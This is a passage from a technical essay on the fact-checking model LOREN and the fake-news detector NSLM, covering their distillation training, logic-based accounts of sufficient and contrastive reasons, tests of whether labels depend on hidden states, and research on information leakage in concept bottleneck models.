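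A weight sets the balance between the two targets. Hu and colleagues start it low because a teacher made from an untrained student predicts poorly, then raise it during training. LOREN and NSLM keep it constant, at 0.5 in their standard versions.

LOREN and NSLM also build the teacher differently. Their teacher is the rule-derived label $y_z$, which the product formulas compute from the encoder's states, and their student is the decoder. Writing $q^T_\phi$ for the teacher's distribution, the combined loss is

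$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid z, x)\big] + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid z, x) \,\|\, q^T_\phi(y_z \mid x, y)\big)$$

The reconstruction term trains the decoder to predict the annotated label. The divergence term keeps the states near the prior, so the encoder departs from the prior only where this helps predict the label. The distillation term trains the decoder's label and the rule-derived label to agree. If the decoder gives "fake" a probability of 0.9 and the rules derive 0.784 from the states, the distillation loss is 0.05. If the rules derive 0.1, the loss is 1.76.

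In LOREN, the correction seems to run mostly from the label predictor to the hidden states, even though the rule is called the "teacher" and the label predictor the "student". The distillation loss depends on the parameters of both networks, so training can reduce it by changing either. Raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 0.5 increased the accuracy of the rule-derived label from 51.9% to 79.7% but left the label predictor about as accurate as before. The label predictor was already accurate, and the distillation loss forced the hidden states to account for its label. In NSLM, the rule-derived labels were likewise inaccurate at a weight of 0.1 and most accurate at 0.5.

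Hu and colleagues found that their teacher generally outperformed their student, whereas LOREN's teacher is slightly less accurate than the decoder. This may be because Hu and colleagues' teacher adds a rule to everything the student has learned, while LOREN's uses only the states.

### One claim through LOREN

For the claim "Donald Trump won the 2020 election", a separate retrieval system, which Chen and colleagues adopted from earlier work, first finds relevant sentences in Wikipedia. Standard language tools then split the claim into the phrases "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election". A parser finds the noun phrases, a tagger finds the verbs, and a named-entity recogniser breaks long noun phrases into smaller ones.

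LOREN next uses the evidence to answer a question about each phrase, written in two versions. One is the claim with the phrase blanked out, such as "Donald Trump ___ the 2020 election". The other is an ordinary question generated by a language model, such as "Who won the 2020 election?" The two versions make up for each other's weaknesses. A blank can be ambiguous, since "he was born in ___" could call for a place or a year, and a generated question may be badly written.

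A reading-comprehension model answers the questions from the evidence, and training it requires no extra annotation either. Chen and colleagues take the 80,035 supported claims, blank out a phrase in each, and use that phrase as the correct answer. They leave out the other claims because a phrase from a false claim may be the wrong answer to the question it was removed to create.

In *AAAI22 loren slides*, from the conference talk, the answers for this claim are "Donald Trump", "lost" and "the 2020 presidential election". LOREN puts each answer back into the claim in place of the original phrase, which gives three *local premises*:

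- Donald Trump won the 2020 election.
- Donald Trump *lost* the 2020 election.
- Donald Trump won the 2020 *presidential* election.

Two of these sentences are false, but this is harmless because each premise tests only the phrase that LOREN replaced. The premise about losing tests the word "won". The choice of answers matters more. "Joe Biden" would have been a correct answer to "Who won the 2020 election?", but it would have placed the error in the name instead of the verb.

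Chen and colleagues checked 238 answers by hand. The model's top answer was right for 95% of phrases in supported claims, 84% where there was not enough information, and 79% in refuted claims. Accuracy is lowest on refuted claims because the question contains something false. A general question-answering model without the special training was right for only 30% to 44%. LOREN keeps the three best answers for each phrase to allow for mistakes.

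The prior comes from a model of *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model takes a local premise and the claim as input. The premise "Donald Trump lost the 2020 election" contradicts the claim, so the prior for "won" leans towards "refuted". Entailment counts as "supported" and neutral as "not enough information". LOREN does not update this model during training.

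Finally, a pretrained language model converts the claim with its premises, and the claim with its evidence, into vectors. For each phrase, the encoder combines the premise vector, the evidence vector and the true label, and outputs probabilities for the three values. During training, LOREN picks one value for each phrase and passes it to the decoder. Picking a single value gives no useful gradient, so LOREN uses the *Gumbel* method, which computes the gradient from a smooth approximation of the choice.

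LOREN's decoder receives the states of all the phrases and two vectors that bypass those states, the evidence vector and a weighted average of the premise vectors. The weights are larger for phrases that the model treats as likely culprits.

### NSLM's three branches

NSLM has no sentence to split into parts, and its rule treats the three states alike. Swapping the names "manipulation" and "repurposing" would not change any label. The labels and the rule therefore cannot determine which state is which, so the architecture has to distinguish the states by giving each one different evidence.

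To detect image manipulation, NSLM converts the picture to the *frequency domain*, which describes it as a sum of regular wave patterns, and passes the result to an image network called InceptionV3. Tampering often leaves periodic traces in the frequency domain, but recompression often does too, and it can happen to an untampered picture when someone saves and shares it.

The branch for cross-modal inconsistency compares the post's picture with its text. One network turns the image into a vector $e_v$ of 256 numbers and another turns the text into a vector $e_t$ of the same length. A *bilinear similarity* then combines them into 256 new features, each with its own learned matrix $W_i$ and constant $b_i$:

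$$u_i = e_v^{\top} W_i\, e_t + b_i$$

Every number in the image vector can thus interact with every number in the text vector, so the model can learn many ways to measure a mismatch.

The image-repurposing branch takes the words that the reverse image search returns, such as "chemotherapy" and "liver cancer" for the insurance post, and turns them into a vector. It then compares this vector with the text in the same bilinear way.

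Each branch feeds its own small encoder network, which also receives the true label during training. The three networks have the same structure but share no weights. The bypass to the decoder carries only $e_v$ and $e_t$, so the frequency features and the search results can influence the label only through the three state probabilities. Unlike LOREN, NSLM passes on these probabilities rather than choosing definite states. The reconstruction term should average the decoder's performance over definite combinations of states. NSLM approximates this by feeding the decoder averaged states, so the bound is no longer strictly guaranteed.

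The prior is a bigger departure from LOREN. Dong and colleagues use "a randomly sampled Gaussian distribution", meaning random numbers from a bell curve. These can take any real value, but a state has only two values, so the model must convert the numbers into probabilities, and the paper gives no formula for this. Whatever the conversion, a random prior contains no information about the post. The divergence term in NSLM therefore pulls the states towards noise, whereas in LOREN it pulls "won" towards "refuted" because a premise contradicts it. The states in NSLM can get their meaning only from the branches, the labels and the rule.

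### Decoding without the label

The encoder needs the label to infer the states, and the decoder needs the states to predict the label. During training, the encoder uses the annotated label. A new post has no annotated label, so both models begin with random states. The decoder predicts a label from these states and the input features, and the encoder then infers new states from the predicted label. These two steps repeat until neither the label nor the states change. LOREN converges after two or three rounds.

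The model therefore computes the first label from the bypass and some random numbers, before it has inferred any state from the input. It then infers the first meaningful states given that label. For example, if it has labelled a post fake, it infers how someone faked it. This is reasonable, but it means that the states start out as an account of a label the model has already chosen.

The procedure can also reinforce its own mistakes. The encoder always receives the correct label in training, so it doesn't learn to handle a wrong one. If the first prediction for a fake post is "real", an encoder that has learned the rule perfectly will mark all three states as absent, whatever the search results contain, which makes the decoder more likely to answer "real". The reverse can happen with a real post. How often this happens is unclear, since neither paper reports how the results vary with the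 random start. LOREN could have started from its inference model's output, which at least draws on the evidence, but Chen and colleagues used random starts with every prior they tested.

### GE-NSLM and vision-language models

NSLM's image networks were already old when it was published. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that NSLM scored a few points below a comparable black-box detector and suggests the detector's more advanced vision models are the likely reason.

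GE-NSLM uses large vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, to add general knowledge that NSLM's branches lack. That knowledge might help with the post about the American mathematics textbook. GE-NSLM otherwise keeps the core of NSLM's training method. Its accuracy is "competitive" according to He and colleagues, a more modest claim than the best results that Dong and colleagues reported for NSLM.

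The fourth state, "Others", makes the labels less informative about the states. Four states have sixteen possible combinations, and a "fake" label is consistent with fifteen of them. "Others" also has no characteristic evidence, whereas manipulation has compression traces and repurposing has search results. A model could satisfy the rule on every training post by marking "Others" as present whenever the label is "fake" and absent whenever it is "real", and training on the label alone would not push it to use the other three states.

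## When does an active hidden state count as a reason for the label?

Once a model has assigned a value to each state, the rule is a Boolean function that maps these yes/no values to a label. Logicians have worked out what counts as a reason for the output of such a function. They developed the theory mostly for classifiers whose inputs are plain facts, such as exam results, but it also applies to inferred states if we take their values as given.

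### Sufficient and complete reasons

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a rejected applicant with an SAT score below 1450, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. The failed essay and failed interview together guarantee the rejection, whatever the SAT score and grades. The failed interview, SAT score and grades also guarantee it together, whatever the essay result.

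Each of these sets is a *sufficient reason*. Let $z$ be the inferred values of all the states, $K$ the rules and $y$ the label. A subset $\sigma$ of $z$ is a sufficient reason if

$$(\sigma, K) \models y \quad \text{and} \quad (\sigma', K) \not\models y \ \text{ for every proper subset } \sigma' \subsetneq \sigma$$

The values in $\sigma$ guarantee the label whatever the other states are, and dropping any one of them removes the guarantee. Some papers call such a set of values a "PI-explanation" or an "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define the *complete reason* as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". They allow the word "because" only if there is exactly one sufficient reason.

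NSLM's "fake" label for one Weibo post passes this test. The post reported that "pigmen" had appeared at a pagoda in Fujian, and someone had altered the ears in its picture. NSLM inferred only image manipulation, so that is the only sufficient reason for the label.

The post about flight insurance fails the test because it has two active states, inconsistency and repurposing, and each is a sufficient reason alone. Its complete reason is "inconsistency *or* repurposing". The template sentence for this post joins the two states with "and", which misleadingly suggests that the rule needs both. Darwiche and Hirth's theory instead supports saying that the post would be fake even if its image matched its text, because the image comes from another context.

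### What would have to change

A *contrastive explanation* explains why the classifier didn't choose the other label. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a minimal set of values that could change the label if altered. The rejected applicant has three: the interview alone, the essay and SAT score together, and the essay and grades together.

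Ignatiev and colleagues prove that sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every sufficient reason. The failed interview belongs to both of the applicant's sufficient reasons, so passing it would remove both. A better essay would remove only one, so the SAT score or the grades would have to change too.

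For NSLM's rule, the reasons are as follows:

| Active states | Label | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Manipulation, inconsistency | Fake | Manipulation; inconsistency | Both together |
| All three | Fake | Each of the three | All three together |
| None | Real | Absence of all three | Each of the three |

If the manipulation and inconsistency states are both active, switching off manipulation alone leaves the label "fake", because inconsistency still guarantees it. The label changes to "real" only if both are switched off. An experimenter who switched off one state at a time would see no change and might wrongly conclude that neither state matters.

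In the 2020 paper, a "necessary reason" was the only sufficient reason for a decision. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) instead uses the term for contrastive explanations.

### Why "real" depends on the whole list

One active state, such as an altered picture, can be a sufficient reason for a "fake" verdict, but the only sufficient reason for a "real" verdict is the absence of every state on the list. With thirty states instead of three, that reason would consist of thirty absences.

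The reason for "real" is also the same for every real post, so it tells a reader nothing about the particular post. It is fragile too. If designers add a state to the list, all the old reasons for "fake" remain sufficient, but the old reason for "real" does not. The post with the American mathematics textbook was "real" because it had none of three faults, and a fourth state could have reversed that. (Faults missing from the list are a problem in their own right, which comes later.)

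Conversely, someone has to rebut every active state to challenge a "fake" verdict, but has to establish only one fault to challenge a "real" one.

Known relationships between states can shorten the list of states that make up a reason. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) extends the definition to functions that are undefined for impossible combinations of values. If a repurposed picture never matched its new text, the absence of inconsistency would rule out repurposing, and "real" would require the absence of only two states. But the shorter reason is valid only if the constraint is true, and this one fails for the Johannesburg photograph shared as a picture of Elon Musk's family, which fits its false caption rather well.

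In LOREN, too, the negative verdict has the shorter reason, a single refuted phrase. But LOREN's reason for "supported" is more informative than NSLM's reason for "real", because it consists of a positive finding about each part of the claim.

### A claim with not enough information

LOREN's third label combines the two patterns. For example, the claim that Ashley Cole is Iranian can be simplified to two phrases, the name and the nationality. The correct states are "supported" for the name and "not enough information" for the nationality, so the rule labels the whole claim "not enough information".

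The sufficient reason has to include both values, the supported name and the unknown nationality. The unknown nationality is not enough alone, because a refuted phrase takes priority, and the label would be "refuted" if the evidence refuted the name.

This demands too much, because the name doesn't have to be supported, only not refuted. Darwiche deals with this by allowing a reason to contain a set of possible values, and calls such a reason a *general* sufficient reason. Here it is "the nationality is unknown, and the name is either supported or unknown". In a longer claim, such a reason is that one particular phrase is unknown and the evidence refutes none of the others.

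With three labels, "why not the other label?" is also ambiguous. Darwiche gives the example of an applicant who gets a small loan and could ask either why it wasn't a large one or why the bank didn't refuse. He merges all the labels except the one the person asks about, then looks for the smallest change that leads to that label. For the Cole claim to become "supported", the nationality has to become supported, whereas refuting either phrase is enough to make the claim "refuted". The first answer is probably more useful to a reader, because it identifies the missing evidence.

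Chen and colleagues intend their explanations of refuted claims to be contrastive. They call the refuted phrase the "culprit" and point out that changing "won" to "lost" corrects the claim about the 2020 election. If a claim has two culprits, correcting only one leaves it refuted.

### Reporting uncertain states

If the states are uncertain, a model can report a probability for each one or the most likely combination, and the two can conflict. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) describes an electric circuit with four gates. Current flows if gate A is defective, or if B is defective along with C or D. Given that current is flowing, the probability of a defect is 0.391 for A, 0.649 for B, 0.446 for C and 0.301 for D. Only B is more likely defective than not, yet a defect in B alone doesn't account for the current. In the most likely combination, B and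 C are both defective.

The same thing can happen with a fake post, even after the label is known. If each of NSLM's three states has probability 0.3, the label "fake" has probability 0.657. Conditioning on that label raises each state's probability only to 0.3 / 0.657 = 0.457, so each state, taken alone, is still more likely absent than present.

The most likely combination cannot contradict the label in this way, but it can still be very unlikely. Here, "manipulation alone" has a probability of only 22%, the same as "inconsistency alone" and "repurposing alone".

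Whether an active state counts as a reason also depends on how finely the designers divide the states. Yuan and colleagues discuss a Mr. Smith, who is alive after his holiday. If "hiking" is a single option, the most likely explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the model lists 100 hiking trails separately, each one is so improbable that the most likely explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home. Dividing "image repurposing" into 100 subtypes could likewise remove it from the most likely combination of states, even if the evidence stayed the same.

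Yuan and colleagues prefer to report only the states that matter most. They score each partial combination $x$ by how much more probable it makes the evidence $e$ than its alternatives do:

$$\text{GBF}(x; e) = \frac{P(e \mid x)}{P(e \mid \bar{x})}$$

This is the *generalised Bayes factor*. For the post with probabilities of 0.7 for manipulation, 0.2 for inconsistency and 0.1 for repurposing, the evidence is the label "fake". That label is certain if manipulation is present and has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 if it is absent, so manipulation scores 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6. Inconsistency scores 1.4 and repurposing 1.3. The full combination "manipulation present, the other two absent" scores 1.8, so the method reports manipulation without the two absences, as a sufficient reason would.

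Their method does not allow explanations with "or". With $n$ possible causes there are about $2^n$ such explanations, and one true cause makes every explanation that includes it true, so they see no good way to choose among them. Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason avoids this objection because it is unique, but it requires definite state values. For the post with three probabilities of 0.3, "at least one of the three" still seems the best explanation available.

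### Explaining away

In the example with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the label "fake" raises the probability of inconsistency from 0.2 to about 0.26. If a fact-checker then finds the original photograph and confirms the manipulation, the probability falls back to 0.2. Manipulation alone guarantees the label "fake", so the label is no longer evidence of anything else.

This is called *explaining away*. Once an effect is observed, evidence for one cause makes the other causes less likely. Druzdzel (2013) notes in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that the variables need not be causes in the strict sense, so the idea applies to a logical rule.

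Other rules can have the opposite effect. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of smoke that may come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. Someone who sees the smoke and then finds the flammable material should think an ignition source *more* likely.

Explaining away lowers the probability of inconsistency only to 0.2, its value before the label was known, once the manipulation is confirmed. The manipulation is therefore not evidence that the text and image match. If they don't match, the inconsistency is still a sufficient reason for "fake", even if the manipulation is certain.

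NSLM cannot reproduce this drop, because its encoder treats the states as independent once it has the post and the label.

### Three senses of "reason"

People call an active hidden state a reason for the label when it entails the label under the rule, when it causes the model's output, or when the fact it stands for makes the label true in the world. Each of these relations can hold without the other two.

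An active hidden state can entail the label without causing the output or making the label true. For example, a post might pair a false text with a genuine, fitting photograph that somebody has recompressed. NSLM could misclassify the compression traces as tampering and infer manipulation, which entails "fake". But the network that gives the final label may have used only the text features, and the post is fake because its text is false.

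A feature of a post can cause the label without being a reason for it. The real posts in the Weibo dataset come from a news agency, so a network could learn to recognise the agency's house style and label everything else fake. An informal style would then cause the output "fake", but style is not a state in the rule, and writing informally doesn't make a post false.

A good reason for a label can be true in the world without being the classifier's reason. The picture in the Boston explosion post showed a girl wearing a race bib for a 5K run, so it came from another event, which is a good reason to call the post fake. But NSLM inferred that the picture had not been repurposed. Its states therefore entailed "real", and an active repurposing state cannot have caused the output "fake".

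In the pigmen post, the manipulation entails the label and also makes it true, since someone did alter the ears. Experiments are needed to determine whether the manipulation caused NSLM's output, and the next section discusses this. In a system like DeepProbLog, where the rule computes the label, the states do cause the output. Even there, if two states are active, turning off just one of them would not change the label.

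### Is entailment enough for an explanation?

There is a respectable philosophical case for treating sufficient reasons as explanations. In Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 model of scientific explanation, which Yuan and colleagues summarise, an explanation must be true and must logically entail what it explains. A well-known weakness of the model is that it allows irrelevant facts. "Someone altered the image, and the post mentions Fujian" entails "fake" just as well as the first half alone. Sufficient reasons avoid this problem because they are minimal.

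Entailment also guarantees that two decisions with the same sufficient reason have the same outcome, as Darwiche and Hirth prove. Marques-Silva (2022) complains in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that popular informal methods, by contrast, can produce an explanation that is consistent with both approving and declining the same kind of loan application.

But a guarantee can be uninformative. Darwiche describes a neural network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 pixels. For one image of a zero, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, meaning that the network will classify any image with those three white pixels as a zero. This reveals something important about the network, but hardly anyone would accept it as the reason the image shows a zero. "Image manipulation" seems a much better reason than three pixels, but only if the hidden state with that name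 actually represents image manipulation, which needs a separate test.

Hempel and Oppenheim also required the explanation to be true, and a hidden state is only an inference. Entailment also doesn't show which fact explains which. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says that it rained last night and, when asked why, points to the wet grass. The grass explains why she believes it rained, but not why it rained. NSLM's states are similar, because the model first predicts a label and then infers states that fit it. The states may justify believing the label without having produced it.

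A further difficulty with LOREN and NSLM is that the model may output a different label from the one the rules derive from the states. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) keeps rules about a classifier separate from the classifier itself. For each rule, it measures the share of cases meeting the rule's condition in which the classifier gives the prescribed label, and it calls the rule "coherent" if this share is high enough. The Boston post would count against "no state present, therefore real", but not against "some state present, therefore fake". Measuring the two rules separately is useful because a model's labels could match one reliably and the other poorly. Even a perfect score on both would not establish what caused the output, because the network could reach the same labels in another way.

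It therefore seems fair to call entailment an "explanation" when the rule computes the label and the states are correct. For LOREN and NSLM, "justification" is safer. The wording "NSLM inferred that someone altered the image, and under its rule an altered image makes a post fake" is clumsy but stays within what the logic supports.

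## Does the label actually depend on the hidden states?

In LOREN and NSLM, the network that outputs the label receives both the hidden states and features of the input. It can use the states, ignore them, or use them only when the features are inconclusive. The reader gets the same explanation in every case, such as "fake, because someone altered the image".

A label depends on a state if changing only that state would sometimes change the label. Accuracy cannot establish this, because a model can predict both the label and the states correctly while computing the label from something else.

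### Around the states and back again

In NSLM, a lot of information can reach the label network without passing through the hidden states. Besides the probabilities of three states, the network receives two vectors of 256 numbers each, one for the text and one for the image. Dong and colleagues also tested the same kinds of text and image network as stand-alone detectors. The text network alone labelled 83.2% of the Reddit posts and 82.9% of the Weibo posts correctly, and the image network 72.1% and 56.1%. NSLM reached 92.5% and 88.5%, but the best competing detector, which combines text and image without any named states, reached 90.9% and 87.5%. Text and image features can therefore bring a label network close to NSLM's accuracy without named states.

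LOREN can bypass its hidden states just as well. Chen and colleagues blanked out a growing share of the answers in its local premises, leaving premises such as "Donald Trump won ___". With every answer blanked, LOREN could no longer identify the false phrase and gave all the phrases of a claim the same value, but label accuracy hardly fell. They attribute this partly to the evidence text, which already contains the answers and which the label network receives directly.

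Both models also infer the states partly from the label they have just predicted, so a state can match the label without having influenced it.

### What agreement measures

*Agreement* is the share of cases in which the rule-derived label equals the label the model outputs. Chen and colleagues use it as their measure of faithfulness, and report how it changes with the weight of the distillation loss:

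| Weight of the distillation loss | Output label correct | Rule-derived label correct (soft) | Agreement (soft) | Agreement (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.10% | 51.92% | 53.90% | 54.02% |
| 0.3 | 80.98% | 78.75% | 93.14% | 90.06% |
| 0.5 | 81.14% | 79.66% | 96.11% | 92.94% |
| 0.7 | 80.92% | 80.28% | 96.79% | 93.81% |
| 0.9 | 80.28% | 80.02% | 98.43% | 91.56% |

The 96.11% agreement between LOREN's two labels is a strong result. Two predictors that are right 81% and 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently would agree on only about two thirds of the claims, so the two labels must share most of their mistakes.

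But agreement between the label and the states doesn't show which depends on the other. A label network could ignore the states while the state network sets them from the label alone, marking every phrase as supported if the label is "supported" and one phrase as refuted if the label is "refuted". Agreement would then be 100%, even though the label would not depend on the states at all. A label could also depend entirely on the states and almost never agree with the rule. This would happen if the label network answered "supported" whenever a phrase was refuted and "refuted" whenever all of them were supported.

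LOREN is surely better than the imaginary model, but we can't tell by how much from the table, because the figures would be much the same if the states merely fit the label. Agreement also stayed at 97% in an experiment where LOREN gave every phrase of a claim the same value, so it can be high even when the states contain no information about individual phrases.

Soft agreement also makes the explanations that people would read look better than they are. A reader sees "refuted" or "supported" beside each phrase, without the probabilities, so hard agreement is the relevant figure. At the standard weight of 0.5, hard agreement is 92.94%, so the label does not follow from the displayed values for about 1,400 of the 19,998 development claims. Raising the weight to 0.9 increased soft agreement further but reduced hard agreement to 91.56%.

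A direct test would be to give a trained model's label network the states of a different claim while keeping the evidence and premise vectors the same. If the labels hardly changed, they would depend little on the states. Chen and colleagues vary the loss weight, the prior and the premises, which all change how the states are produced, but they don't make this swap.

### Removing states from NSLM

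Dong and colleagues come closer to a test of dependence, because they compare NSLM with versions that lack one or two of its three states:

| States removed | Accuracy on Reddit posts (Fakeddit) | Accuracy on Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Manipulation | 0.923 | 0.864 |
| Inconsistency | 0.922 | 0.874 |
| Repurposing | 0.923 | 0.874 |
| Manipulation and inconsistency | 0.918 | 0.865 |
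| Manipulation and repurposing | 0.921 | 0.865 |
| Inconsistency and repurposing | 0.919 | 0.861 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that all three states matter, and every removal does lower accuracy. The drops are small, between 12 and 43 of 6,181 test posts on Fakeddit and between 16 and 36 of 1,493 on Weibo. They give one figure per version, with no spread across repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be noise. On Weibo, removing both inconsistency and manipulation gave slightly higher accuracy than removing manipulation alone.

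On Fakeddit, NSLM with only one hidden state left scores at least 0.918, against 0.909 for the best competing detector. So most of its lead there must come from something other than distinguishing three named ways of making a fake.

Even a large drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because removing a state can also remove evidence. For example, without the repurposing state, the label network loses the results of the reverse image search, and accuracy could fall because those results were useful, regardless of what the state meant. The comparison omits the most informative versions, one with no states, which would show how well the bypass performs alone, and one with no bypass.

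Accuracy under different loss weights suggests that the label can depend heavily on the bypass. With a weight of 0.1, the rule-derived labels were poor, but the output labels were about as accurate as at any other weight. Dong and colleagues count this stability in NSLM's favour, since the model gains explanations without losing accuracy. But it also means that NSLM can label posts well even when its states are poor.

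NSLM probably used the bypass when it labelled the Boston explosion post fake with no active state. The reverse search had returned only "Fitness", "Power t-shirts" and "French marathon", which gave the repurposing state little evidence. If the label came from the text and image features instead, the bypass made it correct but left it unexplained. Under a measure of agreement between the states and the label, this post would count as a failure, while the post with the American mathematics textbook would count as a success even though its states and label were both wrong.

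### How a probability can carry a second message

The obvious fix is to remove the bypass. In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, the label network receives only the states, so the label cannot change unless the value of some state changes. But that value can carry information beyond what the state's name suggests.

Take a simplified fake-news detector with two states, manipulation and inconsistency, each present in half of all posts and independent of the other. A post is fake if either is present. Suppose training produces a model whose number for manipulation is

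- 0.9 if someone altered the image,
- 0.4 if the image is intact but does not match the text,
- 0.1 if neither fault is present.

If we round these numbers at 0.5, the manipulation state is correct for every post. Yet the label network needs no other input, because every post with a number above 0.25 is fake. The difference between 0.1 and 0.4, which both round to 0, encodes information about a different state. This is an example of *leakage*, which is information in a state's numerical value that goes beyond the state's stated meaning and helps predict the label.

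Because of leakage, a person who corrects a hidden state can make the label wrong. Suppose a post is fake because its image, though unaltered, does not match its text. A fact-checker confirms that nobody altered the image and changes the manipulation number from 0.4 to 0. If the label network relies on that number alone, the correction changes the label from "fake", which was right, to "real".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this pattern in models trained on the same "either one" rule. A *hard bottleneck* passes only zeros and ones to a separately trained label network. There, the numbers for the first state clustered near 0 and 1 before rounding, as they should. A *soft bottleneck* passes on probabilities and learns the states and the label together. There, extra clusters appeared that depended on the other state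 and on the label. When training put little weight on getting the states right, the distribution looked more like the label's than the state's.

### Two definitions of leakage

Both formal definitions use *mutual information*, written $I(a; b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Uncertainty itself is the *entropy* $H$, measured here in bits. Write $c_i$ for the true value of state $i$, $\hat c_i$ for the number the model computes for it, and $y$ for the true label. Parisini and colleagues compare how much the two values reveal about the label:

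$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(y; \hat c_i) - I(y; c_i)\}}{H(y)}$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. In the example, three quarters of the posts are fake, so $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. The true manipulation state provides 0.31 bits about the label, or 38% of the total. The model's number for manipulation provides 100%, because it determines the label completely. The score is therefore 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the state is never wrong. A companion score, interconcept leakage, similarly measures how much more information the model's numbers for two states give about each other than the true values do.

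Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the model's numbers add once *all* the true states are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

By this definition the example has no leakage, because the true values of the two states already determine the label. The number for manipulation contains information about inconsistency, but inconsistency is also on the list. Now suppose that a fifth of the posts with neither fault are fake because their text is false. For posts with neither fault, the true states then leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. If the model's numbers also encode whether the text is false, all 0.72 bits leak. The definition of Makonnen and colleagues thus counts information from outside the list, while CTL also counts information that has moved from one state to another.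 Either kind can mislead a reader about which fault the label depended on.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate their quantity by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true states and the other from the true states plus the model's numbers, and comparing how much uncertainty about the label remains in each case. They tested this on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage, at 30 levels with five runs each, for datasets of 500 to 10,000 cases and lists of 50 or 200 states. In nearly every configuration, the estimate fell as the true leakage fell. With XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the results were stable, but random forests often produced negative estimates, which are impossible for a quantity of information. They have not tried the measure on real data.

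### What the measurements found

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were indistinguishable by ordinary accuracy. On 3dshapes, a computer-generated image dataset, two soft bottlenecks got every state and label right. They differed only in how much weight training had given to the states. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the inferred states with their true values and compared the resulting label accuracy with that of a label network trained on true states. One model matched that network's accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. In a pair trained on tabular data, both models got more than 99% of the states right, but the shortfalls were 0 and 30 percentage points.

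Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between a model's CTL score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 for the bird photographs. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also clearly positive for hard bottlenecks, where Parisini and colleagues hold that leakage is impossible by construction.

Makonnen and colleagues disagree with Parisini and colleagues about hard bottlenecks, and cite earlier work in which states limited to 0 or 1 also leaked information, though less. The two groups seem to disagree because they define "hard" differently. A state that can only be 0 or 1 can still pass on extra information through its errors, for instance if the model marks a few intact images as manipulated whenever their text looks false. Parisini and colleagues' definition also requires the label network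 to be trained only on true states, so it can't learn to use those errors.

In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, training harder on the states reduced leakage but never eliminated it from soft models. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed a large part of the states from the list, because the remaining numbers took over the missing information. It was also higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label network was too simple for the true relation between states and label. This second result should concern designers who write rules, because a fixed logical rule is about as inflexible as a label network can be. If the rule is slightly wrong, training can improve the labels by distorting the states.

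### Is leakage a fault?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how these models are trained. The training objective encourages the model to produce a number from which the state can be recovered, but it doesn't penalise other information in that number. The number could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

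In one of their experiments, models had to name the shape of an object in images from a set called MPI3D. They left the object's horizontal position off the list of states, although it helps to predict the shape. A standard bottleneck model named the shape correctly in 99.9% of cases. Two variants that pass only zeros and ones to the label network reached 24.2%, which is presumably about as much as the listed states can support. The other three quarters of the standard model's accuracy came from information that its numbers were not meant to carry. Knowing those numbers removed 28% of the remaining uncertainty about the horizontal position, compared with 35% for an ordinary network without named states. The numbers also contained traces of the vertical position, which has no bearing on the shape.

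To reduce leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each number towards a fixed value, +3 if a binary state is present and −3 if it is absent, so that the number can carry little other information. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all measurable leakage on MPI3D, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. On photographs of birds, it lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it reduced the leakage measure only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

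The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% is also the best argument for allowing leakage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out that real lists of states are almost always incomplete. If nobody annotated "scales", a model restricted to the list will be poor at recognising reptiles, and few people will want to use it. He also objects that critics call leaky models "uninterpretable" without defining the term in a way that anyone could measure. In practice, researchers check whether the labels are right, whether the states are right, and whether labels improve when people correct the states. He argues that a leaky model can do well on all three checks if training also penalises wrong labels when every state is set to its true value. He calls leakage that remains after such training *benign*. He accepts that leakage can do harm, for example when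 a model relies on a spurious cue, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general.

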